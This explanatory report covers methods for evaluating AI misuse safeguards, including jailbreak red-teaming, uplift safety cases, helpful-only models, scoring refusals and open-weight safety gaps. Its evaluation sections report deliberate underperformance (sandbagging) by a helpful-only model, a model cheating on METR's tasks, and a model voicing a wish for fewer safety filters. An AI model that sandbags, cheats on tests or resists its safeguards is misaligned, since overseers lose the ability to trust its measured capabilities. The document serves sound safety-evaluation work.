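Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so the 8.5% doesn't add to the jailbreak results' evidence about the bare model. Without safeguards, the attacks might succeed 9% of the time, which would mean that training accounted for most of Astra's resistance, or 25% of the time, which would mean that Astra alone was hardly better than Sol's published figure. Testing both models with the safeguards off, using the same attacks and 15 attempts, would show which is the case.

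### The AI Security Institute's principles

None of these results shows how much resistance is enough. The AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse set out a process for deciding, in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the evaluation assumes.
2. List the safeguards planned for the product.
3. Gather evidence that they work, from human attackers, fixed tests and automated attacks, with outsiders either collecting the evidence or reviewing it.
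4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

The fifth step needs a way to translate attack results into risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which several of the institute's researchers helped write, proposes one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is about a fictional company whose model would be dangerous without safeguards, and novice attackers with less than $30,000.

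### From attackers' effort to risk

The company has experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. The team's members can tackle the requests in any order and word them as they like. They are paid more if they succeed and own no shares in the company. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer. Each member's results form a curve that shows how many requests they got answered and how much time they spent evading safeguards.

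The company tests account bans separately because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the company tells red team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team tries to get around the identity checks for new accounts and determines how long that penalty should be.

An "uplift model" then estimates how much the delay reduces harm. Let *Q* be the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, and *E*(*r*) the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. A novice who would have made a certain amount of progress in *r*/*Q* days now needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days:

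*p*_after(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_before(*r*/*Q*)

The yearly risk is *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *a* is the expected number of attempts to cause harm, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of how long novices are willing to keep trying. The risk is calculated with *p*(*t*) from before and after the company adds safeguards. The uplift is this risk minus the risk if nobody released the model.

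Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that ten novices attempt an attack each year. Each makes two requests a day and needs answers to 60 of them to have a 10% chance of success. With an unprotected model this takes 30 days, and 40% of the novices persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 a year. If safeguards add 45 days and 5% of the novices persist for the full 75 days, the expected number falls to 0.05. If 0.01 successes a year would be expected without the model, the safeguards reduce the model's uplift from 0.39 to 0.04 successes a year.

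Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is least suitable when a few answers can cause serious harm, or when the harm follows too quickly for the company to react. The company keeps testing after release and allows itself a month to fix a dangerous weakness. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the company's limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a fix within a month would have come in time.

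### Applying the method to safety training alone

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends testing components separately and then combining the results, because testing everything at once is often impractical. To apply this to safety training, the tester removes the classifiers and bans, then measures only how long it takes to get past the model's refusals. Suppose getting past the refusals adds 5 days in the example above, and 33% of the novices persist for 35 days. The expected number of successes is then 0.33 a year and the uplift is 0.32. Training on its own prevents 0.07 successes a year, and all the safeguards together prevent 0.35.

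The tester can't assume that the filters account for the other 40 days. An attacker facing both layers needs a prompt that defeats both, and finding one may take longer than defeating each layer separately. It may also take no longer than defeating the stronger layer, if the two tend to fail on the same requests. Testing the filters around a helpful-only model would help show which is true.

Time is also a less reliable measure of effort once the filters and bans are gone. An attacker who can't be banned can automate thousands of attempts while doing something else, so the tester should report both the attacker's working time and the number of attempts.

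The red team should design its attacks for the model alone. A jailbreak designed for the whole product may include features that help it get past the filters but don't help against the model, or even make the model's answers worse. Reusing only such jailbreaks would make the safety training look stronger than it is.

The tester also has to keep the model unchanged during the test. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company retrains both the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If that continues during the test, later attackers face a different model than earlier attackers did, and the result partly measures how quickly the company fixes vulnerabilities.

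How well the bare model must withstand attack also depends on whether it is hosted or its weights have been stolen. For a hosted product, the bare model's curve is one piece of evidence among several. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes the weight of a single source of evidence from the question a safety case addresses, which is whether all the sources together justify deployment. Weak refusals may be acceptable if the other layers are strong. If the weights are stolen, the training has to meet the whole requirement by itself. The company can't patch the thief's copy, so the month allowed for repairs offers no protection, and a universal jailbreak discovered a year later will still work.

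## Running dangerous-capability tests on a helpful-only model

Attack tests measure how hard it is to get a forbidden answer out of a model, but reveal little about how much harm that answer could do. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure the potential harm more directly by giving a model, often a helpful-only one, tasks that stand in for steps towards serious harm.

### The worst-case argument

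A helpful-only model represents the worst case for refusals, in which every attacker has already got past them. If the model still can't do a dangerous task, its lack of skill prevents the harm, and safety training isn't needed to prevent it. If it can do the task, safeguards such as trained refusals, filters or protection of the weights have to prevent the harm.

A model's capabilities limit how much its safety training can contribute to its safety. Suppose training makes a model refuse 99% of requests for help with some dangerous task. If the model would otherwise succeed 2% of the time, the training prevents about 2 successes per 100 requests. If its successor would otherwise succeed 60% of the time, the same refusal rate prevents about 59, thirty times as many.

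Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show why a helpful-only version is needed to tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to do it. On three tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later snapshots scored lower than earlier ones because they refused more often. A helpful-only snapshot, which didn't refuse, scored highly. Someone who saw only the lower scores might have concluded that the model was losing the ability.

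A high score shows that the model can do the task, unless it cheated, but a model that scores low might still succeed with further training or under different conditions. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better elicitation (the prompting, tools and further training that bring out a model's full ability) might produce higher scores. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is error-prone even for very experienced researchers.

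### Two ways to make a helpful-only model

A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving out refusal training, training the refusals away afterwards, or combining the two. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Its developers filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the training data, then used a reward model, which scores answers, to train the model to answer every query.

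Leaving refusals out of training isn't always enough to produce a helpful-only model, because base models already refuse some harmful requests. In 2026, researchers trained several open base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics problems. The models followed instructions on other subjects too, but some still often refused harmful requests. A developer who starts from such a model may have to add training that rewards compliance.

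Either approach can produce a model that differs from the production model in more than its refusals. A helpful-only version that branched off from an early snapshot will lack whatever the production model learned afterwards, and it may do worse for that reason alone. Extra training to comply may have changed how the model reasons or how readily it contradicts a user. A tester should therefore ask when the two versions diverged and what training each has had since.

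Readers can't tell from the name "helpful-only" how willing a model is to carry out harmful tasks. In its biology tests of Opus 5, Anthropic describes the helpful-only version as having its "harmlessness safeguards removed". In its influence-campaign test, it describes a variant with "reduced harmlessness training". These may be the same model, but one with reduced training might still decline some tasks.

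### Anthropic's snapshots and the highest score

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. Some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work, so the company included all their scores in its assessment. For Opus 5's automated biology tests, it again used several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

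Taking the highest score across snapshots is a cautious way to decide whether a model needs stronger protection, but the results don't describe any single model, since the best scores on two tests may come from different snapshots. The highest score also tends to rise with the number of snapshots. If five snapshots are equally capable and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the five will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Comparing two models by their highest scores is therefore unreliable unless both were tested with the same number of snapshots. Anthropic doesn't say which snapshot produced each of Opus 5's highest scores, so readers can't tell how much refusals lowered the trained snapshots' scores.

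Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.59 on a virology test with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. It scored below the level of concern on a test of getting past the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, although it says it's hard to be fully confident that a model has crossed that threshold.

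Under the worst-case argument, the safeguards then have to prevent the harm. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty programme, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights, but not the model's own refusals. Anthropic may take refusals for granted, or may not want to depend on them for this kind of harm.

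### A capability that falls short

Opus 5's influence-campaign test had the opposite result. Anthropic gave helpful-only models a simulated set of social media platforms, with tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results, and had them run a campaign lasting several weeks. The simulation banned accounts and limited how fast the model could post. In one scenario the aim was to discourage support for a candidate, and in the other it was to inflame social divisions. Each model tried each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty. These are the median scores at the hardest level, out of 32:

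| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run such an operation by itself and would need substantial human direction for many of the steps. The fully trained versions of all four models refused the tasks.

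Refusals are therefore not what prevents Opus 5 from running a fully automated campaign, but they may still prevent a good deal of harm. The helpful-only version earned 73% of the available points in one scenario and 81% in the other, so it could probably help a team of people who supplied the direction it lacked. The trained model also refuses to help that team. Whether safety training matters here depends on whether the feared harm is an autonomous campaign or one run by people with a capable assistant, and a test designed around autonomous campaigns can't show how much it matters for the other kind. Anthropic also gives no pass mark for these scores, so its conclusion depends on its own judgement of what the models did.

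### Astra's helpful-only scores

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry, which means it may meaningfully help novices create known threats, so it already needs safeguards. OpenAI used a helpful-only version to test whether the model reaches the next level, "Critical". A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

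The tests use previously unpublished laboratory data, and the tasks are stand-ins for more dangerous work. In the first, the model predicts how single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function, after seeing measurements for about half of the 411 changes. OpenAI scores this by R², the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain. In the second, the model predicts and ranks measurements of how well certain viral proteins allow entry into cells. In the third, it predicts which mutations will appear as viruses that infect bacteria evolve alongside small loops of DNA called plasmids. This last score measures error, so lower is better.

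| | Production model | Helpful-only model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-function prediction | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cell-entry ranking | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Co-evolution error (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only model did better on two of the tests and worse on the first, protein-function prediction. Refusals can't explain the lower score, because the helpful-only model is the version that doesn't refuse. Chance or other differences in training could explain a gap of this size. OpenAI doesn't describe how it made this version, which it calls "a new helpful-only model".

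For protein-function prediction, OpenAI says it reports the higher of the two results. It doesn't give a reason, but one follows from its view that scores are lower bounds. If the helpful-only version scores 0.35 and the version with its refusals intact scores 0.40, the higher score is the better estimate of what someone could get out of Astra. A tester who assumed that the helpful-only version always shows the full ability would have reported 0.35.

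Here the choice between the helpful-only and production models doesn't change the conclusion, because both score below the thresholds. In protein-function prediction, their scores differ by 0.05, and the better one is 0.20 below the threshold. In cell-entry ranking, they differ by 0.03, and the better one is 0.30 below. The co-evolution gaps are harder to judge because the scores are logarithmic. If the scores are averages per mutation in natural logarithms, the helpful-only model gave the mutations that really occurred about 1.7 times as much probability as the production model did. To reach the threshold, it would have had to give them about 24 times the probability it did.

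The thresholds are much less certain than the scores. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also acknowledges that the tasks are less threatening than the work they stand in for. A score below the threshold is therefore evidence that Astra lacks the dangerous ability, but it doesn't show how well the task predicts that ability.

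Even a score of zero can be hard to interpret, as a test that OpenAI is retiring shows. The model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Both versions of Astra scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and generally weaker model, scored 7.6%. Refusals are unlikely to explain Astra's result, since the helpful-only version also scored zero. But the result doesn't clearly show a lack of ability either, because the older model did better and picking one protein at random would presumably be right about 20% of the time. Astra may have tended to answer that none would bind, or several. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had inferred from a label left in the test environment that there was a single right answer, so the test could also have overstated a model's ability.

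### SecureBio's assessment

SecureBio tested two of Astra's checkpoints (another word for snapshots) for capability, one of them helpful-only, with OpenAI's production classifiers off. It also tested two configurations with safeguards. The capability results that OpenAI published come from different checkpoints:

| Test | Astra checkpoint | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Pre-release | 57.8% | not given |
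| VCT, second version | Pre-release | 57.7% | not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Pre-release | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| World-Class Biology | Pre-release | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Reproducing published biology models | Helpful-only | 83% | 69% |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Helpful-only | 0.728 | 0.726 |

The two virology scores are the highest SecureBio had recorded. The first four scores leave out questions the model refused, and this correction can itself distort a result. They come from the pre-release checkpoint, so they aren't strictly worst-case results, even though the classifiers were off.

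In the fifth test, agents had to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and their score was the share of the published performance they reached. Astra's 14-point lead over Sol is hard to interpret because OpenAI specifies a helpful-only checkpoint for Astra but not for Sol. If SecureBio tested a version of Sol that refuses, some of the gap may come from refusals. The screening comparison is clearer because both models were helpful-only. They scored almost the same. Astra produced the first response to earn full credit on both of the screening test's criteria, but SecureBio's experts doubted its efficiency and reliability, so they couldn't tell whether it would work in practice.

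In another test, both Astra checkpoints generated designable proteins within the limits on time and computing power. No model SecureBio had previously tested had done so. If the pre-release checkpoint was trained to refuse, its refusals evidently didn't prevent it from succeeding. For the six tests in the table, OpenAI gives a score from only one of the two checkpoints, so readers can't compare them to see how much refusals lowered the scores.

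### Side effects of helpful-only training

Training a model to comply with harmful requests can change much more than its refusals. In 2026, researchers examined five existing helpful-only models, three based on Claude models and two on Alibaba's Qwen models. All five had side effects, several of which could make a capability score too low.

The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and the helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 sometimes did. A tester who assumed these models were fully willing would count some of their refusals as inability, which is the error the helpful-only model was meant to prevent. Testers can avoid this by counting refusals on the helpful-only version as well.

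Most of the models also agreed with users who expressed delusions. A model trained never to refuse a request may also become less likely to point out mistakes. This could lower its scores on several of OpenAI's biology tests, which require the model to find the error in a laboratory procedure. The researchers didn't test whether such scores fall, so this is only a plausible concern.

The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 also deliberately underperformed on simple arithmetic more often than the ordinary version when given a goal that a good result would put at risk. The ordinary version often identified the situation as a test and did the arithmetic properly, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal first. The other four helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less. Dangerous-capability tests don't normally give a model such a goal, so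 this doesn't show that Opus 4.5's scores were too low, but a model that never refuses may still not do its best.

Other side effects matter more when testers use the helpful-only model as the baseline for measuring safety training. One of the Qwen-based models recommended crimes in reply to innocent questions, and the version of Sonnet 4 occasionally said it wanted fewer safety filters. If a tester compares such a model's misconduct with the production model's, some of the difference will reflect damage from the compliance training, and safety training will look more useful than it is. The models also tended to ignore system prompts that told them to refuse harmful requests, although they followed other system prompts. If a tester compared safety training with safety instructions in the system prompt, the instructions would therefore look weaker than they would with a model that had never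 learned to refuse.

The compliance training seems to cause much of this. When the researchers trained versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply, the models developed many of the same problems, while the same amount of harmless training produced no severe misalignment. The researchers reduced most of the problems by also training the models on a written description of a coherent helpful-only character. This didn't reliably stop the models from agreeing with delusions, and models that were also trained on synthetic documents about the character deliberately underperformed more often.

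The helpful-only GPT-4o had milder side effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. The researchers then trained the helpful-only and safety-trained versions on incorrect information to see whether this would cause emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that spreads far beyond the subject of the training. Both versions developed it to a similar degree, so the safety training that taught GPT-4o to refuse requests had added almost no protection against it.

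### Deliberate underperformance

A model that answers every question can still sandbag, which means answering badly on purpose. It might do this in a dangerous-capability test to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. Helpful-only training isn't designed to prevent sandbagging, and a model that did it well enough would make the worst case look harmless.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6. The transcripts came from the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes, unhelpfulness and any sign that the model had considered them. A researcher then reviewed every assessment with a nonzero sandbagging score or a fairly concerning finding. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. If the grader could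 recognise every case, finding none in 1,000 transcripts would put the true rate below about 0.3%, but the grader might miss a model that underperformed without writing about it.

Anthropic therefore also looked for abilities that seemed to disappear during training. Among about 200 tasks with enough trials, it found eight on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. Three were the weapons-related tasks on which the later snapshots had refused. Two were AI research tasks on which even the worst snapshot did well, and one was a cybersecurity task where the drop came from a quirk in how the model handled shorter contexts. The last two were weapons-related tasks with very few refusals. Anthropic didn't fully understand why scores fell on those two, though a brief investigation suggested the variation was harmless.

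This second check can catch a model that starts to sandbag partway through training, but it would miss one that had underperformed from the first snapshot, or a small drop in performance hidden by general improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could easily escape its checks. It thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes saying so in their reasoning, but expects the concern to grow as models become more capable.

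For Opus 5, Anthropic reviewed 850 transcripts, including 500 from biology tests of a helpful-only snapshot. The grader flagged 18 as at least slightly concerning or strange. In 16 of them, the model found a way to score higher but declined to use it because that would have been gaming the test. Declining lowers the score but doesn't hide any of the ability the test is meant to measure. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected its results.

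OpenAI concluded from its own tests that, if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company would probably be unable to catch it reliably.

This uncertainty matters somewhat less when a model scores far below the threshold. For sandbagging to have changed OpenAI's conclusion on cell-entry ranking, both versions of Astra would have had to score at least 0.30 below their true ability on a test where the threshold is 0.75. That is much more sandbagging than a model capable of 0.76 would need to fall below the threshold. A developer whose model falls just short therefore has much weaker evidence that the model's lack of ability, rather than its safeguards, prevents the harm.

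### Which developers report helpful-only tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from helpful-only models, but neither uses them for every test. Anthropic uses them for automated biology tests and for tests involving influence campaigns, but the cybersecurity transcripts in its sandbagging review came from the final version of Opus 5. OpenAI uses them for the most sensitive biology tests. When it tests how much a model helps novices, it reports the ordinary model's scores and adjusts them for refusals.

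xAI is less clear. It reports "pre-mitigation" scores for Grok 4.20, from before it had put safeguards in place, but doesn't mention a helpful-only model. Elsewhere in the same card it counts refusal training as a safeguard, which would mean that the scores come from a version without it. But it also says that results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. If xAI only switched off the input filters, refusals could have lowered some of the scores.

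The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight AI developers, covering models up to late 2025. It lists helpful-only versions among the testing methods for only one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison summarises what developers disclosed, so an omission doesn't prove that a company never ran such a test. For example, it lists nothing similar for OpenAI's GPT-5, though OpenAI had already published scores for a version of o1 without mitigations.

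The other entries vary widely in detail. The institute describes Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro at length but mentions no helpful-only version. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but didn't disclose its methods. The institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. For Z.ai's GLM-4.6, it notes only that the final safety tests used the released version.

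Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 all have public weights. Since users can remove the refusals from such models, a helpful-only score would be the best available estimate of the dangerous capabilities the public has received.

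## Correcting capability scores for refusals

Outside testers often have no access to a helpful-only model, and developers don't run one on every test. Without one, they have to measure a dangerous capability on a model that refuses some of the questions, which can lower its score, as it did for the later snapshots of Opus 4.6.

### Three ways to score a refusal

Suppose a test has *N* questions, of which the model answers *C* correctly and refuses *R*. The remaining *N* − *C* − *R* are wrong answers. The tester can calculate three scores:

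- the raw score, which treats refusals as failures: *C*/*N*
- the upper score, which treats refusals as successes: (*C* + *R*)/*N*
- the exclusion score, which leaves refused questions out: *C*/(*N* − *R*)

Each score rests on a different assumption about *q*, the share of the refused questions that the model would have got right if it had tried. If it had answered every question, it would have scored (*C* + *qR*)/*N*. This equals the raw score if *q* is 0 and the upper score if *q* is 1. It equals the exclusion score if the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, so the exclusion score is never below the raw score or above the upper score.

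Since *q* can't exceed 1, the upper score is the most the model could have scored in that run. This bound holds only for the same prompts, tools and number of attempts, and only if the tester has detected the refusals correctly. OpenAI can therefore call its adjusted scores a conservative upper bound on performance and still treat its evaluations as a lower bound on the capability that better elicitation could reveal.

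### Astra's tacit-knowledge test

The choice of score matters most on one of the four tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help novices create known biological threats. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually gain only by working in a field. The threshold is 80%, a baseline OpenAI derived from the most common expert answer to each question.

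Astra's raw score was 63.33%, which rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals and safe completions as successes. If OpenAI scored each question once, Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong, so its exclusion score is 38/44, or 86.4%. Astra misses the threshold on the raw score and passes it on the other two.

Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach 80%, so it would have had to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. Guessing among the four options would get about 4 right, for a total of 70%. If Astra were as accurate on the refused questions as on the ones it answered, it would get about 14 right. Whether it would have reached 80% therefore depends on how much harder the refused questions are for it than the rest, and the scores alone don't measure that.

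Any answers Astra gave to the refused questions on other attempts would be direct evidence about *q*. In an appendix on two smaller models, OpenAI lists the metric for this test as "cons@32", which normally means that the model answers each question 32 times and the tester scores its most common answer. If OpenAI tested Astra the same way, the 16 refusals are questions that Astra usually refused, and it may have answered some of them on some tries.

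The appendix also lists a score of 79.2% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, but does not specify whether it is adjusted for refusals. If it is the raw score, a single refusal would raise the upper score above 80%. OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biology anyway.

Comparing one model's unadjusted score with another's adjusted score can mislead. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on this test before adjustment and 83.8% after it. OpenAI plotted GPT-5.4's unadjusted score beside the GPT-5.6 models' adjusted scores, and it warns readers that this is why GPT-5.4 looks weak. The best adjusted score among the GPT-5.6 models was 84.1%, almost the same as GPT-5.4's.

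### Three verdicts that don't change

On the other three tests, Astra's result is the same whichever score the tester uses. The virology test has 322 questions, some with images. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, and TroubleshootingBench has 156 about procedures that aren't available online. The exclusion scores below are calculated from the other two scores, assuming the difference between those two is the share of questions Astra refused.

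| Test | Threshold | Raw | Refusals excluded | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% |

Astra passes the virology test and TroubleshootingBench even if every refusal counts as a failure (the raw score), and it falls below the ProtocolQA threshold even if every refusal counts as a success (the upper score). A tester needs a helpful-only model, or some other evidence about the refused questions, only when the threshold lies between the two scores.

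OpenAI uses the upper scores and concludes that Astra is above three of the four thresholds, whereas the raw scores would put it above two. The upper score is the cautious choice when a high result leads to stronger safeguards, but it is a poor measure of progress from one model to the next because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

OpenAI acknowledges a milder version of this problem. It says Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in reported scores mostly to safety training rather than to changes in capability.

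The TroubleshootingBench results partly support this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, almost the same as Astra's raw score, so the jump appears only after the adjustment. But Astra got as many questions right as Sol while declining about 15% of them. If it had answered those and got half right, it would have scored about 56%. It would have matched Sol's score only if it had got nearly all of them wrong. Part of the jump could therefore be real improvement. This is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't say whether Sol's score is adjusted, and it thinks the test may be close to saturation. On ProtocolQA, Sol's 43.5% lies between Astra's raw and upper scores, so there is no sign that either model is better.

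### When excluding refusals gives the wrong answer

The exclusion score would be a good estimate of capability if models refused questions at random. They probably don't, because safety training teaches them to refuse hazardous questions in particular. Excluding those questions overstates a model's capability if they are the hardest ones, and understates it if the model knows the hazardous material well.

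Suppose a test has 60 ordinary questions, of which the model gets 80% right, and 40 hazardous ones, of which it refuses 30.

- If it would get 40% of the hazardous questions right, its true score is 64% and its exclusion score is 74%.
- If it would get 90% of them right, its true score is 84% and its exclusion score is 81%.

Refusals can cluster strongly in particular tasks. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with the content filters off, the model refused nothing on the virology test. It partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at a task on evading DNA-order screening, and it made a refusal statement every time SecureBio asked it to plan a full protein-design workflow with possible harmful uses.

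In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version of Sol meant for release refused the screening task outright. If a model refuses every attempt, its raw score is 0%, its upper score is 100%, and its exclusion score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. The helpful-only version of Sol found a known but inconvenient way past one commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts. The release version had therefore refused something it could do, and its raw score would have been far too low.

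Excluding refusals can leave too few answers to support a comparison. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.5 after SecureBio excluded refusals, but Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. If a model refuses 90% of a test and gets 80% of the rest right, it scores 8% when refusals count as wrong and 98% when they count as right, so its true score could be anywhere in between.

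Excluding refusals can also change which model comes first. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% with refusals excluded, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. GPT-5.5 therefore had the higher raw score, at least 51% compared with about 48% for GPT-5.4.

Testers have to decide how to score cheating, just as they do refusals. R&D World reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models' capabilities, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often during an evaluation. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in human working hours, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks, and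 the confidence interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

### Detecting refusals

All of these corrections depend on knowing which responses are refusals. OpenAI says it uses "probes" to identify refusals but doesn't describe how the probes work. In machine learning, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Testers without access to the activations can search the responses for typical refusal phrases, read them, or have another model grade them. SecureBio separates blocks by a content filter from refusals by the model, and counts partial answers that cite safety concerns as refusals by the model.

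The upper score will be too low if the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, and too high if the tester counts wrong answers as refusals. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's upper score would fall below 80% only if at least 7 of its 16 apparent refusals were actually wrong answers, so small detection errors wouldn't change that verdict.

Safe completions are much harder to count than flat refusals. A flat refusal of a multiple-choice question is easy to spot because the model picks no option. A safe completion of an open-ended question may be fluent and relevant but lack the one detail the grader is looking for, and a model that couldn't supply the detail might write much the same thing. If the tester counts such an answer as a success, the model may get credit for an ability it lacks, but if the tester counts it as a failure, the tester may miss a dangerous ability.

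A stated safety reason helps distinguish refusal from inability, but models don't always give one. In one of SecureBio's conversations, GPT-5.4 said it was withholding details to avoid giving operational help, while GPT-5.5 just suggested legitimate sources instead. The tester can also ask harmless questions of similar difficulty. If the model answers those precisely and becomes vague only on hazardous ones, it is probably withholding something.

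Some refusals still contain a correct answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 would refuse to recommend a tool for a hazardous task and then name several suitable ones. The three formulas don't allow for a response that is both a refusal and correct. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, gives 30 correct answers without refusing, and refuses 60 times, but 15 of those refusals contain a correct answer. Its raw score is 45%, and adding all 60 refusals would give an impossible 105%. The tester has to count the 15 only once, which gives an upper score of 90%. SecureBio drops every run with a refusal statement from the exclusion score, which here would leave 30 correct answers out of 40, or 75%. In a measurement of safety training, the 15 are failures, because the user gets the help despite the refusal.

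Readers can rarely check all this from published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers sometimes report the same benchmark differently, as with SecureBio's virology test. A tester can avoid most of the confusion by publishing the number of refusals that contained correct answers and the number of attempts per question, along with *N*, *C* and *R*. Readers can then calculate whichever score they need.

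### Why the gap doesn't measure resistance to attack

If no response is both refused and correct, the gap between the raw and upper scores is *R*/*N*, the share of questions the model refused. This gap depends heavily on the questions. Astra's is almost 27 points on the tacit-knowledge test but only 4 on ProtocolQA. The gap may also include wrongful refusals, since a scientist could have good reasons to ask many of these questions. So the gap on one test can't be treated as the contribution of safety training.

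The gap is measured without an attacker, so it also can't show whether the refusals would hold against one. SecureBio didn't test jailbreaks systematically, but it weakened some of GPT-5.5's refusals by presenting the requests as benign. If two models refused the same requests, they would have the same gap even if this method overcame all of one model's refusals and none of the other's.

GPT-6 Sol, for example, matched Astra's score of 0.998 on the most severe requests in OpenAI's ordinary biology test. But it refused 81.3% of the jailbreaks meant to get severe biological help, while Astra refused 98.2%, so GPT-6 Sol failed to refuse about ten times as often.

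## Making the comparison on open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it without filters or a system prompt. They can also make a second version that doesn't refuse and send both versions the same requests. Outsiders can therefore publish the comparison that developers of closed models run in-house with their helpful-only models.

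The result also matters most for these models, because safety training is the only protection left in a downloaded copy, and it can be removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove it, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

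### How the safety gap is defined

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the released model and the same model with its safeguards removed. The researchers know of no benchmark that measures it directly, and publishing one with expert answers could itself be dangerous. They estimate it from two separate tests instead:

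effective dangerous capability = knowledge accuracy × compliance rate

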